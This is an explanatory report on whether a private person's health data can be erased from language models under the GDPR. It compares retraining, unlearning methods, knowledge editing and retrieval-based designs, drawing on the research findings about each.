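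To save space, the clinic would keep only the combined model and recalculate Ines's term when she asked for deletion. It would need her records for that, so it would have to keep her personal data to be able to remove their effect.

In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) keep the base weights fixed and train adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the model's layers. They train the first adapter on slice 1 of the data, the next on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If someone asks to delete a record in slice 3, the developer switches off the third adapter and all later ones, without immediate retraining.

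This also discards what those adapters learned from other people's records. The researchers therefore train several versions with the slices in different orders, and switch to the version that loses the least. Language models with up to 13 billion parameters performed about as well with this method as with ordinary fine-tuning.

Neither method would help Ines if the newspaper article was in the base model's training data. Kuo and colleagues say their approach cannot remove data from a model already pretrained in the ordinary way.

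### Copies and derived models

Retraining does not change copies of the old weights that other people have already downloaded. Grasshoff and colleagues note that Llama models have had more than a billion downloads. They suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like that of other software, but the files are very large and developers have few ways to make people install the new version.

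A company that has fine-tuned the old model would have to repeat that work on the new one. Other companies train their models on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Meta allows this for Llama 3.1. If one of the answers mentioned Ines's lymphoma, the model trained on them may have learned about it even though its developer never had the newspaper article. Distillation can happen on a large scale. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models. Retraining Claude would not change what MiniMax's models had already learned from those exchanges.

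Old copies of a model can also help people find out what a developer removed. Wu and Pang (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, used a model from before the deletion to steer the retrained one towards the missing text, and recovered deleted information from a simulated medical diagnosis dataset. Someone who had kept the old weights could do the same with the published replacement to look for people whose diagnoses had been removed.

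## Can facts about one person be edited out of trained weights?

A developer that cannot afford to retrain its model can try to change the existing weights. Approximate unlearning uses a short burst of extra training, meant to undo what the model learned from a particular text. Knowledge editing calculates a small change to the weights that replaces one fact with another. Both are cheap enough for a university laboratory, and both can stop a model from revealing Ines's lymphoma to the landlord. But researchers who test more thoroughly often find that the information is still in the model.

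### Training a model to forget

Approximate unlearning starts with two collections of text. The forget set holds what the model should lose, here the newspaper article and perhaps some questions and answers based on it. The retain set is a sample of other text that the model should still handle well. The extra training lowers a combined loss:

*L* = *F* + λ*R*

*F* shrinks as the model gets worse at the forget set, *R* grows if the model gets worse at the retain set, and λ sets how much *R* counts. The developer must already know what to put in the forget set. Staufer points out that unlearning methods assume developers have this knowledge, and designed the test for associations with a person's name partly to provide it.

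The simplest choice for *F* is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. Training with this *F* is called gradient ascent, and it moves each weight in the direction that makes "lymphoma" less likely after "Ines Maurer is recovering from".

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains why this wrecks the model. The loss, −ln *p*, has no maximum. When the probability of "lymphoma" drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, the loss rises from 6.9 to 13.8. The training steps don't get smaller once the model has stopped giving the answer, so they keep changing weights that also produce all the model's other text. In the paper's tests, performance on other tasks soon fell to zero and the model wrote gibberish. Stopping early helps, but the right moment varied between cases with no clear pattern.

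Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), takes smaller steps as the model forgets. It adapts a method that trains chat assistants on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse ones. If *p*₀ is the probability the original model gave to the unwanted answer, *p* is the current probability and β is a positive constant, the loss for that answer is

*F* = (2/β) · ln(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)ᵝ)

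This cannot fall below zero. Each step is the gradient ascent step multiplied by

2*p*ᵝ / (*p*ᵝ + *p*₀ᵝ)

At the start *p* equals *p*₀, so the factor is 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once "lymphoma" is a hundred times less likely than at the start. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

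A model treated with NPO and a retain set tends to answer questions about the forgotten material fluently but wrongly. That is harmless when the material concerns an invented author, but the model could say that Ines has a different illness, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Developers can instead train the model to answer "I don't know", but Zhang and colleagues found that such models also gave that answer to common-sense questions.

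Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's internal calculations. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called its representation, which the next layers build on. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how RMU pushes the representations of the forget set towards a fixed random point. If *h*(*x*) is the representation of a token, *u* a random direction and *c* a scale, then

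*F* = ‖*h*(*x*) − *cu*‖²

The retain term keeps the representations of other text close to their old values. The later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal for every token of the article.

This approach comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which aimed to remove hazardous knowledge. An early version steered the representations towards those of a novice instead of a random point. It cut a 7-billion-parameter model's score on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing gives 25%), while its general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still lists RMU among the most widely used methods. But scrambling representations works better for removing a whole subject than a single fact about Ines, who doesn't mind the model knowing where she teaches.

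### Rewriting one fact

Knowledge editing rests on a theory about where models keep facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". Scrambling the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average across 1,000 facts. Restoring the model's internal signals one at a time then showed which brought the answer back. A single signal in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward layers.

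A feed-forward layer processes one token at a time, using two large grids of weights. According to the researchers, the first grid produces a key *k*, a list of numbers that represents the subject, such as Ines Maurer. The second grid, *W*, turns the key into a value *v*, which contains what the model has learned about the subject. This one grid can hold many facts because it only has to satisfy *Wk* ≈ *v* for each.

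Their editing method is called ROME, for rank-one model editing. Suppose an engineer wants the model to complete "Ines Maurer was treated for" with "flu":

1. The software runs short texts ending in "Ines Maurer" through the model and averages the keys it finds at the last token of her name. This gives *k*.
2. It searches for a value *v* that makes the model answer "flu" without changing its general description of her.
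3. It changes *W* so that her key produces the new value, while disturbing the other stored facts as little as possible.

The formula for the third step is

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

*C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which the researchers estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. To see what the edit does to somebody else, take a person with the key *q*. The layer's output for that person changes by *v* − *Wk*, the full change for Ines, multiplied by

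(*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*q*) / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

The fraction is 1 for Ines herself, because *q* = *k*. It should be close to zero for an unrelated name, but it will be close to 1 for another woman called Ines Maurer, because the key comes mostly from the name. Editing therefore has the same weakness as a name filter, although other details in a prompt can shift the key somewhat.

### What the landlord could still find out

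After a successful edit, the model completes the original sentence, and usually paraphrases of it, with "flu". In the 2022 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in all cases with the original wording and in 96.4% of cases with a paraphrase. Facts about similar subjects mostly survived, with a score of 75.4% compared with 78.1% before editing.

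Those tests set a low bar for erasure, because an edit passed if the new answer was more likely than the old one. A model that gives "flu" a probability of 40% and "lymphoma" 30% would pass, yet the landlord might well see the true diagnosis after asking twice.

Reversed questions are a bigger problem. "Which teacher at the school had lymphoma?" doesn't contain Ines's name, so the model looks up a different key, which the edit was not designed to change. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT," which introduced ROME, acknowledges that the method's edits work in one direction only and that the reversed statement needs its own edit.

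The model may also keep facts that imply the old one, such as that Ines had chemotherapy or that her colleagues organised a charity run while she was ill. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well single ROME edits carried over to related questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose only from 7 to 17 out of 100, while the score for preserving other knowledge fell from 57 to 23. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) calls it "surface compliance" when an edited model gives the new answer without having properly learned it.

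The engineer could add edits for the chemotherapy, the run and the reversed question, but edits about the same person can interfere with one another. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method for this situation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method's overall score dropped from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

An edit also needs a replacement answer, so editing suits the right to rectification better than the right to erasure. A wrong date of birth, as in noyb's Austrian complaint, is the kind of fact that editing methods can replace. Changing Ines's lymphoma to flu would add a false statement about her health to the model.

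### Thousands of edits

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to many facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, looks for the best compromise between the new facts and those the layer already holds. It collects the new keys in a matrix *K* and calculates *E*, the difference between the values the layer should produce and those it does produce. The change to the weights is then

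Δ = *EK*ᵀ(*C* + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹

*C* again represents the existing keys, and scaling it up protects old facts more strongly. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it used six. The first makes up a sixth of the difference, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last makes up the rest. After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%.

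Erasure requests arrive over time, not in one batch. When Meng and colleagues applied the editing method ROME 10,000 times in a row, GPT-J learned only 21.0% of the new facts and answered 0.9% of the unrelated questions correctly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that successive edits erode a model's knowledge slowly at first, then ruin it abruptly.

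Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, trace the collapse to a few dominant patterns in the weights. A model's general abilities depend heavily on these patterns, and each edit disturbs them a little more. Shielding the patterns from change preserved much of the models' general ability through as many as 20,000 edits. However, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) still reports a gap on Llama 3 8B between 10,000 edits made one after another and the same edits made in a batch.

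A developer could avoid successive edits by going back to the original weights each time and applying its whole list of changes at once. But it would have to keep a model that still contains information about Ines's illness, along with a list of everything people wanted removed.

### How researchers measure forgetting

The best-known early test, TOFU, uses 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on 20 questions and answers about each author, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They also train a second model without the data on those authors, as a standard for perfect forgetting. A statistical test compares the two models' answers, and a *p*-value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference.

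In the 2024 experiments on Llama 2 7B, NPO combined with a retain set was the only method to pass at 10% while largely preserving the model's abilities. With adjusted settings, it passed even at 50% and 90%. But failing to find a difference doesn't prove none exists. TOFU is also easier than Ines's case, because its model learns about the authors in a brief final round of training, not from a single article among trillions of tokens.

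MUSE, another benchmark from 2024, uses news articles and the *Harry Potter* books. Its name stands for "machine unlearning six-way evaluation", after its six criteria:

- The model does not recite the forgotten text.
- It cannot answer questions about the content.
- Nobody can tell from its behaviour that the text was in the training data.
- It still performs well on other text.
- The method copes with large amounts of text.
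- The method copes with repeated requests.

For the third criterion, researchers again compare the result with a retrained model. *SHRED* (2026) explains that both negative and positive scores indicate failure. A negative score means the text is still detectable as training data, while a positive score means the text is less predictable to the model than material it has never seen. Excessive forgetting therefore also leaves a trace.

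*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports some of the better recent results on MUSE. On the news articles, its method lowered the recitation score to about 1 out of 100 and the question-answering score to about 19. On the books, the scores were about 1 and 31. The models had almost stopped reciting the text but could still answer some questions about it. Some of the correct answers may be guesses, since a model that had never seen the text would also get some right.

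*RWKU* (2024) comes closer to a real erasure request. It covers 200 famous people, whom models already know about from their original training, and contains 13,131 test questions about what a model should have forgotten. These include fill-in-the-blank questions, rephrased questions, and tricks such as role play or switching languages. No retrained model exists for comparison. An unlearning method also has far more material to work with for famous people than for Ines. *RepSelect* (2026) uses 801 passages about just ten of them, whereas Ines has one newspaper article.

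*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for private individuals. It tested 19 removal methods on personal details from the emails of employees at Enron, the collapsed American energy company. A US regulator had made the emails public. Removing one person's details affected what the model retained about others. The effect correlated with how similar the directions were in which two people's details pulled the weights during training (0.73), but not with whether the two had emailed each other (−0.04). Removing Ines's illness could therefore damage what the model has learned about a stranger, and the developer would not know whom to check.

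### Does the information come back?

Companies often compress a model before deploying it, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This can accidentally undo unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that compressing Llama 2 7B to 4 bits per weight weakened most unlearning methods, because rounding removed their small changes to the weights. At 8 bits, results stayed close to those of the uncompressed model. Gradient ascent, one of these methods, still appeared to work at 4 bits, but only because it had damaged the whole model.

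Newer methods hold up better. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) concentrate the changes in the layers that matter most for forgetting, and report much more durable results on MUSE and TOFU. After 4-bit compression, the self-correction method's question score on the MUSE news articles rose from 19 to 29, and its recitation score rose from 1 to 6. Neither score rose on the MUSE books.

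Private details behave differently from general knowledge. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then used five common methods to remove some of these details. Compressing the model restored little of the removed information. After one method, the model mostly produced nonsense when asked directly for a removed postcode, but the researchers still recovered up to 97% of those postcodes using full access to the weights.

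Further training can also restore information a model seemed to have lost. Chen and colleagues developed two strategies to make forgetting more durable, but 30% to 32% of the private details still came back. They attribute this to "shallow forgetting", meaning that most methods mainly change the last layers, which shape the answer, and leave much of the information in the middle layers intact. RMU was more resistant to this recovery than methods that only change the answers, but it reduced the model's general performance.

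If the new training data contained a fact, the fact's return doesn't prove that the model still held it. Even so, these results make it hard to call most approximate unlearning erasure. In many cases, the information stays in the weights and the model stops outputting it, as it would if it were trained to refuse.

Under the EDPB's test for anonymity, how much this matters depends on who has the weights. A landlord using a chat window will not analyse the weights, so a developer that keeps them on its own servers can argue that hiding the information is enough to make a leak unlikely. That argument is much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download.

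### Three goals that sound alike

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that much of the debate confuses different goals. A developer can remove a document from the training data, try to remove what the model has learned about a subject, or suppress certain answers. According to the paper, achieving one does not guarantee the others.

A model retrained without the article about Ines can still infer things about her by combining general knowledge with what a user types. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a user enters some public details about a person, and the model infers that person's health from those details and what it learned from similar people. If the landlord writes that Ines lost her hair and missed half a school year, the model may suggest cancer even if its training data never mentioned her.

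Removing the knowledge itself is harder to define. Developers can delete documents from a dataset, but what a model has learned from many documents together has no clear boundary. Unless a developer deletes enough, the illness can still be deduced, but deleting too much also removes harmless information. For example, the article about the charity run also describes the colleagues who organised it, and they may be happy for people to read about it.

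Suppressing answers removes neither the document nor the knowledge. Bogen and colleagues classify most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression, even those that change the weights, because they make an answer less likely but don't guarantee that the training data no longer influence the model.

So the right method depends on the complaint. If Ines mainly objects that a landlord can learn about her cancer, suppressing the answer helps her more than deleting one article. But suppression does not address the complaint that the company trained on her health data without a legal basis.

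### Is a reasonable effort enough?

A developer may still be able to comply with the law. Bogen and colleagues themselves argue that legal duties often require reasonable efforts, not perfect results. They suggest that regulators might expect a developer to do its best to remove the training data and suppress related answers, but not impose a massive fine if the model still produces something similar.

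They find some support in a 2019 Court of Justice judgment on how widely Google must remove search results. The court required Google to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for all EU countries, but not worldwide. Where necessary, Google also had to take measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching the links by searching for the person's name, though a determined user could still find them.

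But the judgment concerned access to links, so it supports imperfect suppression more than imperfect erasure. A developer could rely on proportionality, as the CNIL does, to defend a method that leaves traces. Its defence would be weaker if it told Ines her data were gone after testing only whether they still appeared in the model's output.

### What could a developer show an authority?

A developer that uses approximate unlearning has to verify the result, but Grasshoff and colleagues note that there is no standard way to do this. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 measures on 150 unlearned models, which gives some idea of how many measures a developer could choose from to get a favourable result.

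A convincing file for Ines's request would need several kinds of evidence:

- a record of where the article was in the training data, what method the developer used and which version of the model it changed
- the model's answers before and after, including answers to paraphrased, reversed and indirect questions
- the probability of "lymphoma" after her name, compared with other illnesses and with the same sentence about an invented teacher
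- the results after compression and further training
- checks that the model still works and has not lost or garbled information about other people.

Hu and colleagues argue that an outside auditor needs access to the weights, because questioning the model is not enough. They propose measuring how often the model gets the supposedly deleted details wrong, both in normal use (α) and after the auditor has tried to recover them (β). If α is 0.95 and β is 0.05, the model appears to have forgotten almost all of the details, but most are still recoverable. If β stays high, the auditor has failed to recover the details, though a better auditor might succeed. Hu and colleagues describe their techniques as simple and far from optimal.

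Some established tests could mislead an authority. Chen and colleagues tried a popular method for telling whether a text was in the training data, on which a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.436 before unlearning, when the model still held the data, so it could not have detected a difference afterward. An authority that saw only the later score, 0.424, might take it as proof of success.

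The evidence is also a new record of Ines's diagnosis, because testing whether a model links her to lymphoma requires writing the diagnosis down. The developer may be entitled to keep this record to defend itself against legal claims, but should restrict access to it and delete it when it is no longer needed.

### Erasure can expose the person who asked

Suppose a provider offers both the March and June versions of its model, and the landlord asks each about Ines. Lymphoma appears in the March version's answer, but the June version's answer has nothing about her health. The landlord now knows about the illness and can guess that she asked the provider to remove the information.

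Unlearning can also expose the data it is meant to remove. According to Grasshoff and colleagues, people who can question a model before and after unlearning are better at working out whose data it was trained on. In some studies, they reconstructed the deleted data with high confidence. Both exact and approximate methods carry this risk. Access to one version of the model may sometimes be enough. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) examines how outsiders can discover which prompts a developer trained its model to forget.

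A provider that has not published its weights can reduce the risk by withdrawing the old version as soon as the new one is ready. It can also process many erasure requests together and release the result with other updates, so that a changed answer reveals less about any one person.

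## How can a model look facts up instead of memorising them?

Editing and unlearning try to remove a fact from a model's weights. A developer can instead keep the fact in an external store where the model looks it up, and erase it by deleting the record. This helps Ines only if the weights do not also contain information about her lymphoma, and the available designs differ mainly in how far they keep such facts out of the weights.

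### Adding a store to a finished model

The most common design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds retrieved text to the prompt. The developer trains the model in the ordinary way and connects the store afterwards. Software cuts the stored documents into passages of perhaps 100 words and ranks them against each question. One popular ranking method, BM25, looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight, so "Maurer" matters more than "teacher". Another compares the lists of numbers that represent the question (*q*) and the passage (*d*):

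similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

Deleting the newspaper article from the store stops the model from retrieving it, but doesn't remove what the weights hold from training on it. Developers who want the best answers will often train on an article and store it too, because retrieval still helps with text the model has already seen. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and compared stores of new text with stores of text the models had already trained on. The familiar text brought 72–92% of the improvement that new text did.

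### Mixing in stored neighbours

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, let the store influence every word the model generates. Their design, called kNN-LM after the "*k* nearest neighbours" it looks up, needs no extra training. The store has one entry for each token in a collection of text. The entry's key is the model's internal representation of the words before that token, and its value is the token. The newspaper's sentence about Ines produces several entries, including one with the key for "Ines Maurer is recovering from" and the value "lymphoma".

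As the model generates text, the software finds the stored keys closest to the current context, 1,024 of them in the experiments. Each neighbour counts as a vote for its value, and a neighbour at distance δ has a vote proportional to e^(−δ), so close matches dominate. If *s*(*y*) is the share of the vote for a word *y*, and *m*(*y*) is the probability from the model's own weights, the final probability is

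*p*(*y*) = λ · *s*(*y*) + (1 − λ) · *m*(*y*)

Here λ is the weight given to the store. A value of 0.25 worked best when the store held the same kind of text as the training data.

Suppose the model never trained on the article and gives "lymphoma" a probability of 0.001, while 90% of the neighbours' vote goes to that word. The combined probability is about 0.23. After the developer deletes the article's entries, the nearest neighbours are sentences about other patients. If 2% of their vote goes to "lymphoma", the combined probability drops to about 0.006. But if the model had memorised the sentence and on its own gave the word a probability of 0.9, the combined probability after the deletion would still be 0.68.

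Deletion therefore works properly only for text that the model never trained on. Khandelwal and colleagues found that such text can still be very useful. They trained a model with 247 million parameters on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and let it retrieve from a store of about 3 billion tokens. Its perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better) was 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion tokens.

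That result is for predicting Wikipedia text, which is very different from running a chat assistant. The store is also enormous, because every token needs its own entry. The researchers compressed most of their keys to 64 bytes. At that size, the keys for Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion training tokens would take up about a petabyte, and the software would have to search them before generating each new token.

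### Training with retrieval from the start

Retrieval can also begin during training. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) introduced DeepMind's RETRO, which looks up passages similar to the text it is learning from and uses them to predict what comes next. Retrieval still improved predictions in models with 7 billion parameters. On some datasets, RETRO matched ordinary models ten times its size.

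With retrieval switched off, RETRO still performed about as well as an ordinary model. This is convenient for users but bad for erasure, because it suggests the weights had learned about as much as they would have without a store. The training loss still covered every word, including the facts.

In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) inserted web search queries and their results into the training text of models with up to 3.3 billion parameters. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way and given access to search did at least as well on knowledge questions as an ordinary 3.3-billion-parameter model. Without search, the search-trained models answered fewer questions correctly than ordinary models, so they had probably memorised less. They were also more likely to follow a retrieved page that contradicted their training, such as one with the wrong birth year for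 Albert Einstein.

That tendency would help someone who wants false information corrected, since a corrected page is more likely to change the answer. It would help less with erasure, because the training loss excluded the search results but covered the original documents in full. The model could therefore still memorise any fact in those documents.

### Keeping whole documents out of the weights

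In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) divided text by copyright risk. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters only on low-risk text, such as old books, court decisions and openly licensed code. They put riskier text, such as news and recent books, in a store that the models use only when generating text.

The trained model alone did poorly on kinds of text that were rare in its training data. The researchers compared it with Pythia, a model of similar size trained on a broader collection, most of it riskier text. Adding a kNN-LM store to the first model closed 90% of the perplexity gap between the two, averaged over 14 kinds of text.

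For Ines, this is the cleanest arrangement so far. A copyrighted newspaper article would go into the store, and deleting it would leave exactly the system the developer would have had without it. That meets Bourtoule and colleagues' definition of exact unlearning and takes almost no work.

However, Min and colleagues sorted the text by licence, which is a poor guide to whether it contains personal data. Legal documents made up 86% of their public-domain text. Court decisions name people and often describe their injuries, debts and divorces, and the researchers did not filter out personal information. To use SILO to comply with the GDPR, a developer would have to sort documents by the information they contain about people, which is much harder than checking a licence.

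### Keeping single facts out of the weights

A model can learn useful things from the article about Ines, such as how journalists write and what a charity run is, without learning her diagnosis. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, therefore kept the documents in the training data and tried to keep only the facts out of the weights. The design is now called a limited memory language model, or LMLM. Training works like this:

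1. GPT-4o marks the facts in a small sample of documents, and a smaller model learns from these examples to mark the rest. The researchers used about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.
2. Software saves each fact as a record with an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Ines Maurer, illness, lymphoma". Wikipedia yielded 54.6 million records.
3. The software inserts a database query and its result into the text, just before the fact. The sentence now reads "Ines Maurer is recovering from (Ines Maurer, illness → lymphoma) lymphoma".
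4. The model trains on this text, but the loss skips the inserted results.

If *V* is the set of positions that hold inserted results, the loss for a text with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on is

*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*xₜ* | all earlier tokens), summed over every position *t* outside *V*

"Lymphoma" now appears twice in the sentence. The loss excludes the first occurrence, which is the query result. It includes the second, but the model only has to copy that one from earlier in the text. If the model gives the copied word a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01, compared with 6.9 in the ordinary training example, where the probability was 0.001. Training therefore does little to store the diagnosis in the weights, though it does teach the model to write the query.

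The finished model writes a query whenever it needs a fact. Software finds the record most similar to the query and inserts that record's value, or the word "unknown" if no record is similar enough.

### How accurate is a small model with a database?

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 382 million parameters and tested them with FActScore and T-REx. FActScore measures, roughly, the share of claims in a generated biography that a reliable source supports. In T-REx, the model completes statements that are missing a fact, such as someone's profession.

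| Model | Parameters | FActScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| LMLM with the database off | 382 million | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Ordinary model, same training text | 382 million | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3% | 67.3% |

The LMLM scored close to Llama 2, a model 18 times its size, but this comparison favours the LMLM because it was trained only on Wikipedia and tested on the kind of facts Wikipedia contains. The ordinary model trained on the same text is a fairer comparison, and the LMLM's FActScore was more than double that model's.

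The researchers also ran TOFU, the unlearning test with 200 invented authors, on a model with about a billion parameters. They deleted the records for 5% of the authors and changed nothing else. The statistical test could not distinguish the result from a model that had never trained on those authors, and the model's other abilities did not suffer. NPO, which makes unwanted answers less likely through further training, damaged those abilities. But the researchers had GPT-4o mark up all 4,000 questions and answers, and assumed that the database then held everything about the authors, an assumption nobody could make about the open web.

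*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) extended the design. Many facts don't fit neatly into an entity, a relation and a value, so the new store holds free-form snippets of text. The software now searches it with the model's internal representation of what it is about to generate, rather than a query written in words. The largest version had 360 million parameters, was trained on 90 billion tokens of web text and could use a store with 2.2 billion entries.

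Co-LMLM scored 21.7% on a set of difficult factual questions called SimpleQA Verified, against 1.3% for an ordinary model of the same size. That put it level with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test is meant to measure what models can answer without looking anything up, so the comparison with commercial models favours a model that has a store. With its store switched off, Co-LMLM scored 0.5%.

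Accuracy alone wouldn't persuade a developer to train this way, because an ordinary model with RAG is sometimes more accurate. A 360-million-parameter model with RAG completed 86.4% of the T-REx statements, compared with 54.5% for Co-LMLM. Co-LMLM did better on questions about obscure people and works, scoring 50.6% against the RAG model's 33.9%. Its clearest advantage is that deleting something from the store has a good chance of removing it from the system.

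Other recent designs suit smaller collections. *KARLA* (2026) trains a model to answer from a knowledge base that an organisation already has, such as a clinic's patient records. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) adds an editable store of facts to an existing model, but the risk of retrieving the wrong fact rises as the store grows. In Ines's case, a wrong match could lead the assistant to tell the landlord about another Ines Maurer's illness. But Feldman and colleagues found that expanding their own store from 240 million to 2.2 billion entries made the system only slightly worse at predicting simple encyclopedia articles.

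### Deleting Ines's record

Suppose the landlord's assistant runs on a limited memory model. To erase the information about Ines's illness, the company would have to take these steps:

1. Find the records. Some may be under "I. Maurer" or "Ms Maurer", and others with the right name may belong to a different woman. Co-LMLM links every entry to its source document, so the company could start from the newspaper article instead of the name.
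2. Delete the records, and also the article in the marked-up training text. The company builds its store from that text, so the record would otherwise return with the next rebuild.
3. Rebuild the search index. Some databases at first only mark an entry as deleted and remove it later.
4. Clear the caches. Many services keep recent search results or whole answers to save time, and these can outlast the record.
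5. Ask about Ines with the store switched on, and check which records the software retrieves.
6. Ask again with the store switched off, to see whether the weights still produce the diagnosis.

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) ran both kinds of test on the 382-million-parameter LMLM. They deleted facts about countries, politicians, sports and other subjects, along with all the alternative names they knew of, and made 12,228 comparisons. With lookups switched off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases.

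With lookups switched on, the model gave the deleted answer more often. The rate was 0.7% with the LMLM's original database and averaged 13.6% with databases that the researchers had filled with closely related records. It was highest for direct questions about countries, where the model still gave 46% of the deleted answers. For instance, after the researchers deleted the record that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States, the software found another record naming it as the seat of the country's government.

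Ines's diagnosis could survive in the same way. The company might delete her own record while another still described the charity run as an event for a teacher with lymphoma. Rewording the question made little difference in the audit, so the company would learn more from reading the neighbouring records. Raeesi and Roed suggest automatically deleting everything sufficiently similar to the target, but that could also remove harmless records about Ines, or about someone else with her name.

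The audit may overstate this problem for a more cautious system, because the audit's software returned the closest record even when the match was poor. A company could have its software answer "unknown" instead, but it would then miss some legitimate matches.

### What the weights learn anyway

The figure of 0.11% is weaker evidence than it looks that the weights hold almost nothing, because about a quarter of the comparisons used databases from which the model had hardly answered anything correctly even before the deletion. In those cases, its failure to answer afterwards proves little.

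Zhao and colleagues' own results are less reassuring, because their model still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements with the database off. Some of these must be guesses, since a model can often work out the missing word from the rest of the sentence, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights. In the audit, the software returned "unknown" to the model's query, which may have made the model less likely to answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues made their model complete the statement from its weights alone. For Ines, the company should run Zhao and colleagues' kind of test and compare the probability of "lymphoma" with that of other illnesses.

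Facts can reach the weights when the software that marks up the training text misses them. Feldman and colleagues checked their annotation on excerpts from 25 Wikipedia articles and found that it missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. That is a good result for software, but at the same rate, a collection large enough to fill a store of 2.2 billion entries would contain roughly 50 million unmarked facts, and the model would train on those as usual.

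The rate could well be higher for private individuals. The instructions for marking up the first examples were to pick facts that people might plausibly search for and skip anything too specific to its context. A teacher's illness reported in a local newspaper might easily be skipped as too specific. The software would also have trouble with a sentence that only hints at the diagnosis, such as one about Ines returning to class in a headscarf after her last round of chemotherapy.

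### Does a model need memorised facts to reason?

A language model that has to look up every fact may struggle to notice connections between them, as a person would. So far, the experiments show little sign of harm. Across five tests of common sense and basic science, the largest Co-LMLM averaged 55.1% and an ordinary model 55.0%. The versions trained only on Wikipedia scored 40.6% and 41.8% respectively. But the tests use short multiple-choice questions, and models this small can't do much complex reasoning anyway. Zhao and colleagues describe reasoning at a larger scale as an open challenge.

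A model also has to start a lookup when it needs a fact. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of Co-LMLM's answers to questions about obscure subjects and found 45 wrong. In 32 of those, the model had retrieved something that didn't contain the answer. In another 12, it had never looked up the right thing. When asked who wrote the screenplay for the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the year, the genre and the director, but not the screenwriter. Forcing a lookup before every answer corrected some mistakes and introduced others.

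This limit may matter less for erasure, because no other task depends on knowing Ines's diagnosis. A developer could leave chemistry and geography in the weights and move only facts about private individuals into a store. The developer would then need software that can reliably tell who is a private individual, and nobody has tested an LMLM divided this way.

### The store brings its own risks

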